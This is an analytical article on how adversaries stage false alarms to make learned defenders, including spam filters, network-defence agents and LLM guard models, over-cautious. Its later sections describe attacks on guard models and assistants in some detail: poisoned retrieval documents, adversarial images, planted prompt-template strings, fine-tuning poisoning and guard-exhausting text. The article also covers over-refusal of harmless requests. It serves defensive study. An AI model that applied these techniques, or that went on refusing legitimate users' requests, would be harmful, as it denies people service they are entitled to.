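# Staged False Alarms: How an Attacker Can Make a Learning Defender Too Cautious, and How to Prevent It

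## What a staged false alarm is and how a defender learns from it

A staged false alarm is an alarm that an adversary sets off on purpose when the event it signals has not happened. Burglars have long used this trick on guards, but it works differently on a learned defender, which is a system whose rule for raising alarms or responding comes from data or changes with experience. Spam filters and many network intrusion detectors are examples. Such a system may learn from each staged alarm. After enough of them, it can conclude that attacks are common and start blocking harmless activity. Because it no longer lets that activity through, it can also lose the evidence that would correct it. The system is then over-cautious, meaning that it blocks or responds more often than the true risk and the consequences justify.

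### The defender's loop

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) studies SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that learns from labelled mail. The filter splits each incoming message into words. It gives each word a score based on how often the word appeared in past spam and in past legitimate mail, then combines the most informative scores into one number between 0 and 1. By default, a message at or below 0.15 counts as legitimate, a message above 0.9 counts as spam, and anything in between counts as unsure. The mail program usually moves spam to a separate folder. Labels arrive afterwards, and the organisation retrains the filter on them, weekly in the paper's example. Retraining changes the word scores that the filter uses for later messages.

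Every learned defender runs some version of this loop: observe, score, compare with a threshold, act, receive a label or an outcome, update. In network defence, the actions are more disruptive. *ADAPTD* (2026) describes a defender that sees only the alerts from an intrusion detector, not the attacker. It uses the alerts to compute a belief, which is a set of probabilities about how far an attacker has got. It can then block traffic between parts of the network, or call in an emergency team that reinstalls every computer. The model penalises the defender for a false eviction, which is a reinstallation when there is no attacker to evict.

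In *ADAPTD*, the defender's belief changes from moment to moment during an incident, while the word scores in SpamBayes change only at retraining. A staged alarm can affect either, but the damage lasts longer when it changes a stored rule such as those scores.

A false positive, or false alarm, is an alarm with no harmful event behind it. A false negative is a harmful event with no alarm. The alarm threshold is the score or probability above which the defender raises an alarm or acts. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but stops more harmless activity. False positives are common even when nobody stages them. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) cites surveys that put their rate between 20% and 32%.

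The label is the weak point of the loop because it often never arrives. People read their inbox and rarely open the spam folder, so they soon notice spam that slips through but may never notice a legitimate message that was filtered out. The defender therefore gets one-sided feedback, learning what a case really was only if it let the case through. Theorists call this apple tasting, because a buyer finds out whether an apple is good by eating it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) traces the model to Helmbold and colleagues (2000) and defines it by a learner that predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. Its more practical example is a company that learns about the applicants it interviews and nothing further about the rest. For a defender, eating the apple means letting a message or connection through, and *Apple Tasting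 Revisited* (2021) lists spam filtering and network traffic classification among the applications.

A defender can get the missing labels through exploration, which means choosing an action that looks inferior to learn whether it really is. For example, a spam filter could deliver a few messages that it rates as spam. A defender that blocks and never explores gets stuck with its rule, because nothing it sees can show that the rule is wrong.

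### False about the intrusion, true about the adversary

*Using False Alarms to Disable Security* (Schneier, 2012) describes an art theft in which the thieves first set off the gallery's alarm several times on a Sunday evening without going in. The guards looked, found nothing and disabled at least one alarm. The thieves then came in through a balcony door. The earlier alarms were false in the ordinary sense, since nobody had entered the building. But the guards were wrong to learn to ignore them, because they were the only sign that someone hostile was at work outside.

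Believing an alarm can also be a mistake. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes an attack that Chung and Mok devised against Autograph, a system that wrote its own rules for blocking computer worms. Autograph identified infected machines by their behaviour, chiefly by whether they were scanning the network, and then inferred blocking rules from their traffic. In the attack, a hostile machine scans the network so that it appears infected, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests to some service. Autograph is right to distrust the machine, but it mistakes these requests for worm traffic and writes a rule that blocks the service's real users. Chung and Mok called this an allergy attack.

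A staged alarm raises two questions, whether the intrusion happened and whether an adversary is active. Most defenders can record only one label, "attack" or "false alarm", so they must answer yes to both questions or no to both.

The usual mathematics has the same gap. Galinkin and colleagues write μ for the probability that an attacker is present, p for the chance that the detector notices the attacker in a given time step, and q for the chance of a false alarm in that step. The probability of an alarm is then

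$$(1-\mu)\,q + \mu\,(p + q - pq).$$

In this model q is the same whatever the attacker does, and *ADAPTD* likewise makes the chance of a false alert independent of the state of the attack. This assumption is reasonable for false alarms caused by a faulty sensor or a clumsy employee, but not for those an adversary stages, which are more common when an adversary is present. A run of staged alarms is therefore evidence of hostile activity, though weak evidence that anyone has broken in. Treating them all as noise ignores the hostile activity, and counting them all as detections overestimates the chance of a break-in.

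### Three senses of pessimism

Pessimism is a belief or working assumption that the situation is more dangerous than it is, and it leads to over-caution. The word has three senses, of which two are errors in what the defender believes or assumes about attacks and the third is a way of making decisions.

The defender may overestimate how often attacks occur. As an invented example, suppose an attacker is present 1% of the time, the detector notices a present attacker in half of all time steps, and false alarms occur in 5% of all time steps. By the formula above, the probability that an attacker is present after an alarm is about 10%. Now suppose that staged alarms have raised the defender's estimate of μ from 1% to 20%. After the same alarm, the defender now calculates a probability of 72%. A defender that acts when the probability is above 50% would have ignored an alarm under the first estimate,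 but now responds to every one.

A defender may also assume too strong an attacker. Galinkin and colleagues tested this in a simulated network of 50 computers, where an attacker spreading ransomware and a defender both learned by trial and error. They trained one defender against an attacker with the same view of the network as the defender, and another against an attacker who saw only the machines it held and their neighbours. Over 500 trial runs in each setting, the defender trained against the better-informed attacker did worse on average, although each defender did relatively better against the kind of opponent it had trained on. The defender that did worse also spent 42% of its moves on the costliest action, restoring a machine to its original state, against 33% for the other. Galinkin and colleagues attributed its worse performance to overreaction to false positives. Its pessimism came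 from the training set-up rather than from staged alarms, so the result shows that such pessimism can harm a defender's performance, but doesn't show that an attacker can induce it.

A defender can also be cautious without overestimating the threat if it follows a maximin strategy. This strategy chooses the action that gives the best result against the worst possible opponent, even when the defender has good reason to believe that attacks are rare and most attackers are weak. Because the strategy doesn't use these estimates, staged alarms can't make the defender more cautious by inflating them, though an attacker can still exploit the caution that the designer built in. It is easy to confuse what a defender assumes about its opponent with how it chooses actions. Galinkin and colleagues, for example, combine the two when they describe training against a fully informed attacker as optimising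 for the worst case.

Some learning methods are pessimistic by design. In offline reinforcement learning, a system works out which actions pay off from a fixed log of past actions and rewards, with no chance to try anything new. An action that the log records only a few times, with lucky results, will look excellent. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the correction that Jin, Yang and Wang introduced, which values an action a in a situation s as

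$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{\text{next}}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a).$$

The first term is the estimated immediate reward, and the second is the estimated value of what comes after. The last term, Γ, is a penalty that grows when there are fewer records. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version for Q-learning, a method that updates such values step by step without a model of its surroundings. The penalty in that version also deliberately lowers the estimates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts pessimism, which keeps the learner to what the data already cover, with optimistic methods, which encourage exploration.

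This penalty is heavier for whichever action appears less often in the log, whether that is blocking or letting traffic through. Suppose the log gives an estimated value of 0.8 for letting a certain kind of traffic through, based on four cases, and 0.5 for blocking it, based on a thousand. Subtracting penalties of 0.5 and 0.03 leaves 0.30 and 0.47, so the system blocks the traffic. A defender can therefore become too cautious by learning from the log of an over-cautious predecessor, with no attacker involved, and anyone assessing a cautious defender should rule this out before suspecting staged alarms.

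### What an attacker gains

The attacker's most obvious gain is getting other people's legitimate messages or requests blocked. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company that competes for a contract and wants its rivals' bids to land in the customer's spam folder. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a similar attack on four guard models, AI systems that screen pictures and text before a request reaches the main model. In its scenario, the attacker invisibly alters harmless pictures and posts them publicly, other people use them in ordinary requests, and the guard model refuses those requests as unsafe. The attack succeeded in 78% to 84% of cases, even though the attacker could not know what text people would send with the picture. It assumed full access to the guard model's internals, which is realistic for models that anyone can download.

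An attacker can also benefit from wasting the defender's effort. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes adversaries who increase the number of detections so that analysts lose time correcting them. It also covers AI agents, which an adversary can flood with minor events that need human approval. MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes a further harm, in which an organisation loses confidence in its system and does the work by hand.

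An over-cautious defender is also predictable, and an attacker can use its responses to cause damage. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (Pauling, Gimson and colleagues, 2022) points out that a false positive in an intrusion detector may trigger the deletion of important data. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026), which concerns the computers that run industrial plant, includes a simple defence for comparison: when any process's score passes its threshold, the defender resets the process with the highest score. Under such a rule, an attacker who can raise a score can choose what gets reset. The experiments do not cover that abuse, but one of the simulated attackers does use the defender's responses as information, avoiding components that were recently reset.

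Finally, the owners may switch the defender off. Nelson and colleagues expect users to do this if their legitimate mail keeps disappearing, and Shi and colleagues expect the same of people whose requests a guard model keeps refusing. An attacker who wants to get in may therefore make the defender over-cautious in order to get it switched off.

Desensitisation is the opposite effect, in which repeated false alarms teach the defender to ignore real ones. It is the older and better-known danger. *Trigger False Alarm* (slashsec, 2026), an entry in a catalogue of physical break-in methods, lists it beside the loss of guards' time. *Locks and Alarms* (Anderson, 2020) reports that radar operators in electronic warfare perform worse once more than about 15% of alarms are false, and that many police forces stop sending a car after three to five false alarms a year from one site. The label a staged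 alarm gets afterwards largely determines which effect it has. Both effects can occur at one site, where the software raises more and more alarms and the guards increasingly ignore them.

### Where staged alarms fit among attacks on learning systems

Nelson and colleagues classify attacks on learning systems by influence, violation, and specificity, a scheme Huang and colleagues also use. Influence distinguishes causative attacks, which change the defender's rule by altering its training data, from exploratory attacks, which target the decisions of the existing rule. The violation is one of integrity if the attack gets something harmful past the defender, or of availability if it makes the defender refuse something legitimate. Huang and colleagues add privacy violations, in which the attack extracts confidential information from the system. Specificity ranges from attacks on one chosen target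 to indiscriminate ones.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled the current official taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It keeps most of this and distinguishes attacks at training time from attacks at deployment time. Definitions of availability differ slightly. Huang and colleagues at one point include any errors, even missed attacks, that are numerous enough to make a system unusable. The narrower definition, which covers only cases where the defender turns away legitimate users or traffic, is more useful for staged alarms.

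Staged alarms are availability attacks in this sense, at least at first. The gallery robbers moved on to an integrity attack once the alarm was off. Staged alarms differ in influence. The altered pictures affect only the guard models' decisions, because the models learn nothing from them. The attack on Autograph is causative, because the blocking rule remains after the packets that produced it are gone, and targeted, because the attacker picks the service. It is also poisoning, which means changing what a system learns by planting examples or outcomes in its data. Vassilev and colleagues call it clean-label poisoning when the adversary supplies the example and the defender's own procedure labels it.

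Researchers have studied the steps from a staged alarm to lasting over-caution separately, but no published experiment appears to combine them in one modern learned defender. Shi and colleagues showed that an outsider can make recent guard models raise false alarms on other people's harmless requests, but the systems they tested did not retrain on the result. The work on Autograph and the spam-filter poisoning by Nelson and colleagues showed that planted examples can teach a learner to refuse legitimate traffic, but those systems are now well over a decade old. Galinkin and colleagues showed that over-reaction seriously harms a defender, in a simulation where the false alarms were random. By the definition of one-sided feedback, a defender that blocks gets no labels to correct itself, and the apple-tasting papers work out how many mistakes a learner makes as a result.

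## Pricing over-caution before the defender is trained

Nobody can measure over-caution without putting a price on responding and a price on failing to respond. Let C be the cost of a response, such as the work lost while a computer is offline. Let L be the loss that the response prevents if an attack is under way, and let p be the probability that one is. A defender that responds pays C whether or not there is an attack. A defender that does nothing pays L if there is an attack and nothing otherwise, which averages pL. Responding is therefore cheaper when

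$$C < pL, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a response costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, the defender should respond whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 5%. Weather forecasters use the same rule to advise people on precautions. *Decisions, decisions…!* by Palmer and Richardson gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

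A high share of false alarms is not enough to show that a defender is over-cautious. If the threshold is 5% and the probability of an attack is just above it, about 19 responses in 20 meet no attack, but the loss prevented in the remaining case is large enough to justify all 20. In the invented example earlier, an alarm meant a 10% chance that an attacker was present. A defender with a 50% threshold would ignore that alarm, but one with C = 1 and L = 20, which gives a 5% threshold, should act on it.

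The rule assumes the response always works. If it stops only half of attacks, it prevents half of L on average, so the threshold doubles to 10%.

### How a wrong price builds in over-caution

Suppose the true values are C = 1 and L = 20, but the designer sets L at 100. The threshold drops to 1%, and the defender now responds to every case between 1% and 5%, where it should do nothing. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives a formula for the average expense that can price this mistake:

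$$\frac{\text{hits} \times C + \text{false alarms} \times C + \text{misses} \times L}{N}.$$

Here a hit is an attack that the defender responded to, and N is the number of cases. If 1,000 cases each have a 2% chance of being an attack, about 20 will be attacks. Responding to all 1,000 costs 1,000 units, while ignoring them all costs 400. A defender that responds to all of them because of the wrong price therefore wastes 600 units, even if no attacker has staged anything. The result would be the same if the designer set L correctly but set C to 0.2, because only the ratio of L to C matters.

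The cost of a response, C, is easy to set too low because much of it falls on people outside the security team, and a simulation may leave it out entirely. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, report on a workshop of 25 experts from universities, industry and government. They warn that if a simulator contains no ordinary users, a defender may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic. If training doesn't penalize disruption, C is zero and so is the threshold.

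Designers of these systems seldom write down C and L, which instead follow from the reward function that gives the defender points after each move. Hicks and colleagues describe a typical defender that loses 2 points when a computer is compromised, loses 1 for restoring a computer and gains 0.1 for not intervening. Restoring therefore scores 1.1 points less than doing nothing. If the defender loses the 2 points at every step, and the intruder would otherwise stay for k steps, then L is 2k and the threshold is 1.1/(2k). The threshold is 55% for an intruder who would stay one step and 5% for one who would stay eleven. A designer can therefore make the defender much quicker to respond by lengthening the simulated episodes, without changing the penalties.

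The error can also go the other way. *Ask the Expert* (2026), which trains a defender with advice from a language model, describes how hidden penalties lead simple agents either to hesitate while an attacker spreads or to disrupt critical services blindly.

### Training against the best-informed attacker

The designer's choice of training attacker can also affect how cautious the defender becomes, even when the penalties are set correctly. Galinkin and colleagues tested this in the ransomware simulation described earlier. They built it by modifying Yawning Titan, an open-source simulator of network defence. Each episode started with the attacker at a random point in a randomly connected network. The attacker won by controlling more than 80% of the computers, and the defender won by removing the attacker or outlasting it.

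The defender earned 5,000 points for winning and lost up to 100 for losing, with a smaller penalty for a narrow defeat. Each move also carried a penalty, from zero for staying idle to 6 points for restoring a computer to its original state.

Galinkin and colleagues call the attacker with the narrow view "zero-knowledge" and the one that shared the defender's view "full-knowledge". Each defender trained against one of these attackers for 3,000 episodes. In the evaluation, both defenders also faced a scripted attacker that neither had encountered in training.

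The defender trained against the full-knowledge attacker did worse overall than the one trained against the zero-knowledge attacker. Both started with fairly good scores, which fell as their attackers learned. The defender facing the zero-knowledge attacker adapted, and its rewards levelled out around episode 3,000. The other never recovered; it settled into limiting its losses and stopped searching for a way to remove the attacker. Training it for up to 10,000 episodes gave even worse results. Its scores clustered just below zero against full-knowledge attackers and ranged from very bad to very good against zero-knowledge attackers. Both defenders did well against the scripted attacker.

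The two defenders also divided their moves differently:

| Move | Cost in points | Trained against full knowledge | Trained against zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |
| Scan the network | 0.5 | 3.22% | 3.19% |
| Slightly reduce a computer's vulnerability | 1.5 | 16.1% | 20.68% |
| Make a computer nearly immune to basic attacks | 4 | 38.83% | 41.33% |
| Restore a computer | 6 | 41.85% | 33.4% |

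### Were the extra restorations an overreaction?

Galinkin and colleagues blamed overreaction to false positives, and the results are compatible with that explanation. However, the move counts do not record which computers were infected when the defender restored them, so some of the extra restorations may have removed real intruders. The paper also gives another explanation for the extra restorations, that a better-informed attacker calls for a more aggressive response.

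The extra restorations also deducted few points compared with losing a game. Weighting each move by the points it deducts gives an average of 4.32 points per move for the defender trained against full knowledge and 3.98 for the other. Over 500 moves the difference is about 170 points, while a win is worth 5,000. How often each defender won must have affected its score far more than the points it lost by restoring computers.

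The experiment also could not measure the cost of responding when nobody is attacking, because every episode contained an attacker. Neither defender had any reason to learn to leave a quiet network alone, and neither stayed idle for more than 1.4% of its moves. Galinkin and colleagues checked whether their chosen costs drove the result by scaling all the action costs together. The pessimistic defender's strategy changed little as long as the relative costs stayed the same. Under the C/L rule, though, a defender should respond less readily when every response costs more and the potential loss is unchanged. The check suggests that this defender had learned which response to choose but little about whether to respond.

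Later work on another simulator separates justified from unjustified restorations, which the earlier work did not. CAGE Challenge 4 is a public contest in which a team of software agents defends a simulated company network. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) re-ran KEEP, one of two learned defenders from this benchmark with public code, and recorded the true state of every computer. KEEP restored about 77 computers per episode, and the attacker held 45.6% of them just before they were restored. At a typical moment the attacker held only 18.9% of the computers that the team could restore, so KEEP chose much better than chance. Still, more than half of its restorations were of clean computers. Each of these lost one point, which accounts for about 42 of the 187 points lost per episode.

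Rice and colleagues also found that, in 71.6% of KEEP's restorations, an alert had named the computer since its last clean-up. Since 45.6% of restorations hit a real intruder, at least 26% hit a computer that an alert had named but no attacker held. Some of those alerts may have been true when they appeared, and the reconstruction may overstate how many there were. Even so, this figure is closer to a count of responses to false alerts than anything in the 2024 experiment. The alerts came from ordinary simulated activity and were not staged.

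These figures still do not show whether KEEP is over-cautious. Its restorations have an average 45.6% chance of hitting an intruder, well above the 5% threshold at which a restoration is worth making, but that average may combine near-certain cases with very unlikely ones. Over-caution depends on the least likely cases that the defender still acts on. To detect it, an assessor would have to group the restorations by how likely an intrusion looked at the time.

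A defender can also correctly detect an intrusion but respond too drastically. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) analysed the first- and third-placed entries in the earlier CAGE Challenge 2. In 65% to 70% of restorations, the attacker had only ordinary user access to the computer, and an action called Remove, which carries no penalty, would have worked just as well. The winning entry spent about 56% of its moves on Remove, as the C/L rule predicts for an action with no penalty, but only 0.26% of its moves were Removes that found such an intruder. Both entries did almost nothing when the simulated attacker stayed inactive, so they overreacted only in episodes with a real attack.

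### When worst-case design is justified

With C = 1 and L = 20, a defender that always responds loses at most 1 per case, while one that never responds may lose 20. A maximin strategy, which considers only the worst result, would therefore always respond, much like buying insurance. If attacks make up 1% of cases, a defender that never responds loses 0.2 per case on average, and one that always responds loses 0.8 more.

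Uncertainty about the attack rate does not by itself justify that extra caution. Suppose the designer believes the rate is probably 1% but has a 10% chance of being 30%. The average is 3.9%, which is below the threshold, so the defender should still do nothing. If that chance were 20%, the average would be 6.8% and the defender should respond. The ordinary rule handles both cases because the expected loss depends only on the average probability.

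Worst-case design makes more sense when the designer cannot justify any such average. This can happen when an attacker watches the defender and strikes where it is least careful, or feeds it evidence, such as staged alarms, to distort its estimates. In a contest where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the maximin strategy also guarantees a minimum result whatever the opponent does. If the loss is so large that C/L falls below any believable probability of attack, the ordinary rule and the worst-case rule lead to the same decision.

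Assuming a well-informed attacker can also be realistic. Hicks and colleagues point out that some attackers gain access to a network months or years before they act. A defender trained only against newcomers to the network may be unprepared for such attackers.

However, an adversary may want to trigger the response itself, because responding takes a service offline. If each response does 1 unit of damage (C = 1) and a successful attack does 20 (L = 20), an adversary who can stage 21 alarms against a defender that always responds does more damage than one successful attack. The worst-case calculation therefore needs to include the damage from responding to staged alarms, and always responding may then no longer be the safest choice.

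Galinkin and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against worst-case training than against worst-case strategies. Training against a strong opponent does not guarantee that a learner finds the best defence against it, and their defender apparently settled on a poor one. A good defence against a full-knowledge attacker might have used either fewer or more restorations.

A designer does not have to choose one attacker in advance. Hicks and colleagues recommend training the defender against varied attackers that change strategy and, where possible, letting attacker and defender learn together. In *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), each side holds a conjecture about the situation, which may be wrong, and adapts during the contest. Such a defender need not keep a pessimistic assumption from training, but an attacker who stages alarms may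 then be able to give it a new one.

### How reward design changes caution

Penalizing every drastic response, the obvious way to make a defender less drastic, seems to have had the opposite effect in one of the two simulators that Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used for *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained 25 defenders with each of several reward functions and evaluated each defender for 1,000 episodes. The simulator, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of the CAGE Challenge 2 simulator and normally deducts 1 point per restoration, on top of penalties for compromised computers. Defenders trained on these rewards made about 86 restorations per 100-step episode. Defenders trained on a much simpler reward, essentially a point for each step on which the network was clean, made about 66, even though there was no penalty for restoring.

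Bates and colleagues suggest that the standard penalties caused this. The penalty for one restoration equals the penalty for leaving an intruder on an office computer for ten steps, so the defender has little reason to restore office computers. The attacker then keeps using them to reach more valuable machines, which the defender restores again and again. About 69 of the 86 restorations were on those machines. The defenders with the simpler reward made 63 of their 66 restorations on office computers and largely kept the attacker there.

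The simpler reward had drawbacks too. On average, it left slightly fewer computers compromised at a time (1.29, against 1.41 under the standard reward), but the attacker disrupted the most important server 0.28 times per episode, compared with 0.03. In the worst 5% of cases, the simpler reward also left more computers compromised.

Results in Yawning Titan depended heavily on who moved first. When the attacker did, defenders with the simple reward restored a computer on all 100 steps, while defenders penalized for restorations did so on about 81. When the defender moved first, those with the simple reward placed decoys instead and made fewer than one restoration per episode, compared with 41 for the penalized defenders. When the order was random, defenders with the simple reward made 59 restorations and penalized defenders made 81. Neither kind of reward reliably limits restorations, so a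 designer has to count them after training.

The main score in this study counts compromised computers and ignores disruption to users, so a defender that restores something at every step can get a perfect score. Bates and colleagues also found no clear justification for the reward values supplied with the Yawning Titan simulator, on which Galinkin and colleagues based their action costs.

A reward function can even give the defender points for acting. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to make a defender more proactive. The defender's main response was to place decoy computers. In the original rewards, placing a decoy lost 20 points and doing nothing had no penalty. In the model's first version, placing a decoy gained 20 points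 and doing nothing lost 5. C was then negative, so placing a decoy scored better than doing nothing even when there was certainly no attacker. A second version gave both choices an immediate penalty of 5 points.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared how long each defender delayed the attacker's first damage, using the number of steps that the delay exceeded in 95% of episodes. The defender that earned points for decoys never achieved the longest delay. With the original attacker settings, it scored 11 steps, compared with 15 for the original defender. The second version did best with the "stealthy" and "aggressive" settings, at 18 and 15 steps.

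The attacker followed a fixed script, so those settings changed only the points that the defender gained or lost from the attacker's moves. The comparison is therefore a test of different values of L. Reaching the attacker's goal, for example, had an immediate value of 150 points in the aggressive setting and 15 in the stealthy one. The defender rewarded for using decoys used them more in the aggressive setting, in 39.5% of its moves compared with 35.1% in the stealthy setting. The second version used them less in the aggressive setting, in 22.4% of its moves compared with 34.2%. Raising L evidently does not make every learned defender act more often. Decoys also disturb ordinary users very little, so these figures measure readiness to act more than harm done.

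Penalties can also be missing from the documentation. Rice and colleagues found that the published reward tables for CAGE Challenge 4 omit the one-point penalty for restorations, which made up 41.4% of KEEP's total loss. H-MARL Expert, the other defender with public code, scored 51 points better than KEEP, and about 40 of those points came from fewer restorations. The simulator also penalizes restorations it never carries out, because it discards any order sent to a busy agent. KEEP normally avoids this by checking whether an agent is free. When Rice and colleagues turned the check off, KEEP's score fell by about 100 points, almost entirely because of penalties for discarded orders. A designer who saw only the score could easily have mistaken the drop for a sign of weaker defence.

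Hicks and colleagues advise designers to justify every reward value by what the defence is for, and to check whether they have accidentally given different things the same value, such as an office computer and an operational server. They also recommend measuring what a defender does, and where, as well as its average reward. For over-caution, this means recording whether each response met a real intrusion, and running the defender on a network with no attacker to measure the harm its responses do. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) warns, however, that a single figure for this harm may miss what users and operators need, and reports that its own defender was very sensitive to false alerts.

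If the designer is unsure of C and L, they can work out the threshold for the whole plausible range before training starts. If C is between 0.5 and 2 and L is between 10 and 40, the threshold is between 1.25% and 20%. A defender that responds at 1% is then over-cautious for any values in these ranges. One that responds at 10% may or may not be, and the designer can't find out which by collecting more training data about attacks.

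## Finding who can set off the alarm

An attacker can exploit a defender's caution only by setting off its alarms. To find out who could do this, a designer can trace each input the defender scores back to everyone able to write or alter it. The designer then estimates how much money or effort one attempt would take each of them, and whom the response would harm. A defender usually acts against whoever sent the request or owns the machine, who may have had nothing to do with the alarm. In the attack on Autograph described earlier, a hostile machine supplied the traffic, and the service's legitimate users lost access.

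Guard models are a good current example because much of the material they screen comes from strangers. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safety checks on its Claude Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so content that the user never typed can trigger a block. For a company assistant that answers questions from documents and the web, the inventory might look like this:

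| Who can cause an alarm | Cost of an attempt | Who suffers the response |
|---|---|---|
| A user typing a suspicious request | Possible loss of the account | That user, or everyone who shares the account |
| The author of a web page or document that the assistant reads | One edit, which may affect many requests | Anyone whose question brings up the page |
| Someone who posts altered pictures online | Some computing for each picture, then nothing | Anyone who uploads one |
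| Someone who tampers with a user's software | One break-in or deception | That user, on every request |
| An insider who can change the guard's training data | Trusted access and the risk of discovery | Potentially every user |

Planted content appeals to attackers because one attempt can affect many people. If a planted item reaches n requests and the guard wrongly refuses a share s of them, the total damage is nsC, where C is the damage from each wrong refusal. With 1,000 requests, a 60% refusal rate and C = 1, the total is 600 units, which is 30 times the loss of L = 20 from one successful attack in the earlier example.

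Charging for refusals makes attempts more expensive for someone who sends them from their own account. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests it refuses before the model produces any output, such as those its biology checks stop. But if planted content set off the alarm, the victim pays the charge.

### Alarms in other people's requests

Many assistants search a collection for documents related to a user's question and pass them to a language model with the question. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted documents containing an obviously dangerous request, so that the model would refuse to answer the user's harmless question. Their attacker could add documents, for example by editing Wikipedia, but couldn't query the model or read the rest of the collection.

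Suo and colleagues tested eight language models on three collections, each containing 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With one planted text per target question, the attack succeeded on 65% to 97% of the questions in one collection and on 25% to 69% in the other two. The attacker knew the questions in advance, and questions are easier to predict for a help desk that gets standard queries than for open-ended conversation. The researchers also tried to elicit answers such as "Sorry, I don't know", so some successes may not have involved safety rules.

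A real product had a similar weakness that was even easier to exploit. Anthropic had published a string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. As Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains, anyone who could get this string into a support ticket, a log or a shared chat could stop Claude from answering other people. If the application kept the conversation history, every later request failed too, until someone removed the string. Frichette cites malware that used the string and reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

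The altered pictures of Shi and colleagues, described earlier, contain a trigger that no human viewer would notice. The attacker changes each picture slightly until the guard's internal representation of it resembles those of unsafe pictures. Shi and colleagues took 200 photographs of everyday scenes and had a language model write ten requests that a user might make about each one, such as edits or questions about its contents. They replaced any request that the guard refused when it came with the unaltered picture, so the alterations caused almost all of the later refusals.

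The success rate of 78% to 84% given earlier matches the results for one guard, Llama Guard 3 Vision. Across all four guards and two limits on how much the picture could change, the rate ranged from 70% to 86%. Common image processing gave only partial protection. Compressing the pictures reduced one success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

The attacker could also choose which violation the guard reported. About 80% of attempts made Llama Guard 3 Vision report the type of crime the attacker wanted, either a violent crime or a sex crime. An innocent user could therefore end up with a record of serious violations, and Shi and colleagues warn that a service may escalate its enforcement after such reports.

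The method needs the guard's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a service that keeps its guard private is much less exposed. Pictures prepared for one guard fooled the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time.

An earlier study, *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025; first released in 2024), found the same kind of weakness in guards that read text. The researchers considered an attacker who inserts a short string into a prompt template, the reusable text that a user's software adds to each request. The attacker might do this by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into adopting a malicious template. The researchers tested the strings on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension.

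An attacker with access to the weights of Llama Guard 3 could make it refuse 97% of harmless requests by adding a string of about 30 characters. An attacker who could only query the guard got 85% to 87% refused when the string was at the start or end of the request, and 51% when its position was random. The same approach never got more than 16% refused by GPT-4o, which had no separate guard in this test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better reasoning protected GPT-4o, but they did not test that explanation. All the models in the study are now old, so these percentages are a poor guide to current commercial systems.

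The study also covered attackers who could add examples to the data used to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular use. Ten examples in which a harmless request was refused made GPT-3.5 refuse 57% of harmless requests. With 20 examples and a trigger phrase hidden in the template, it refused 78%. GPT-4o refused 2% and 12.5% under the same two conditions. Unlike the planted strings and pictures, these examples change the model itself, so they count as poisoning, which the next section covers.

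Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences against the planted strings: making random changes to each request, and adding text designed to counteract the attack. Both reduced the attack's success but left the guard catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and refusing more than 10% of ordinary ones. The researchers advise protecting users' software against break-ins and phishing, and inspecting the whole path of a request by hand when refusals surge.

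### Exhausting the guard

An attacker can also stop a guard from reaching any verdict in time. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied guards that write out their reasoning before an AI agent may take its next action, such as clicking a button or running a command. The researchers planted text that resembled the guard's own safety checklist, and the guard worked through the extra items. When tested alone, the guards wrote 13 to 63 times as much as usual. In a system of several agents, one check took more than 12 minutes.

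This attack slows the guard's checks without needing to cause a wrong verdict, but a time limit can turn the delay into a refusal. Zhou and colleagues tested a web agent on ten shopping tasks, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. When the system blocked every action whose check timed out, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five when there was no attack. When the system allowed those actions instead, the agent completed six tasks but submitted a payment that the guard had not finished checking. Ten tasks are too few to measure the effect precisely, but defenders do have to choose between blocking actions whose checks time out and allowing them unchecked. Logs should record timeouts separately from refusals, because otherwise a slow guard will look like a wave of attacks.

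In a test with a coding agent, text planted in a project's files both slowed the guard and made it rate legitimate actions as dangerous. The text stays in the project, so it can affect later sessions and other developers.

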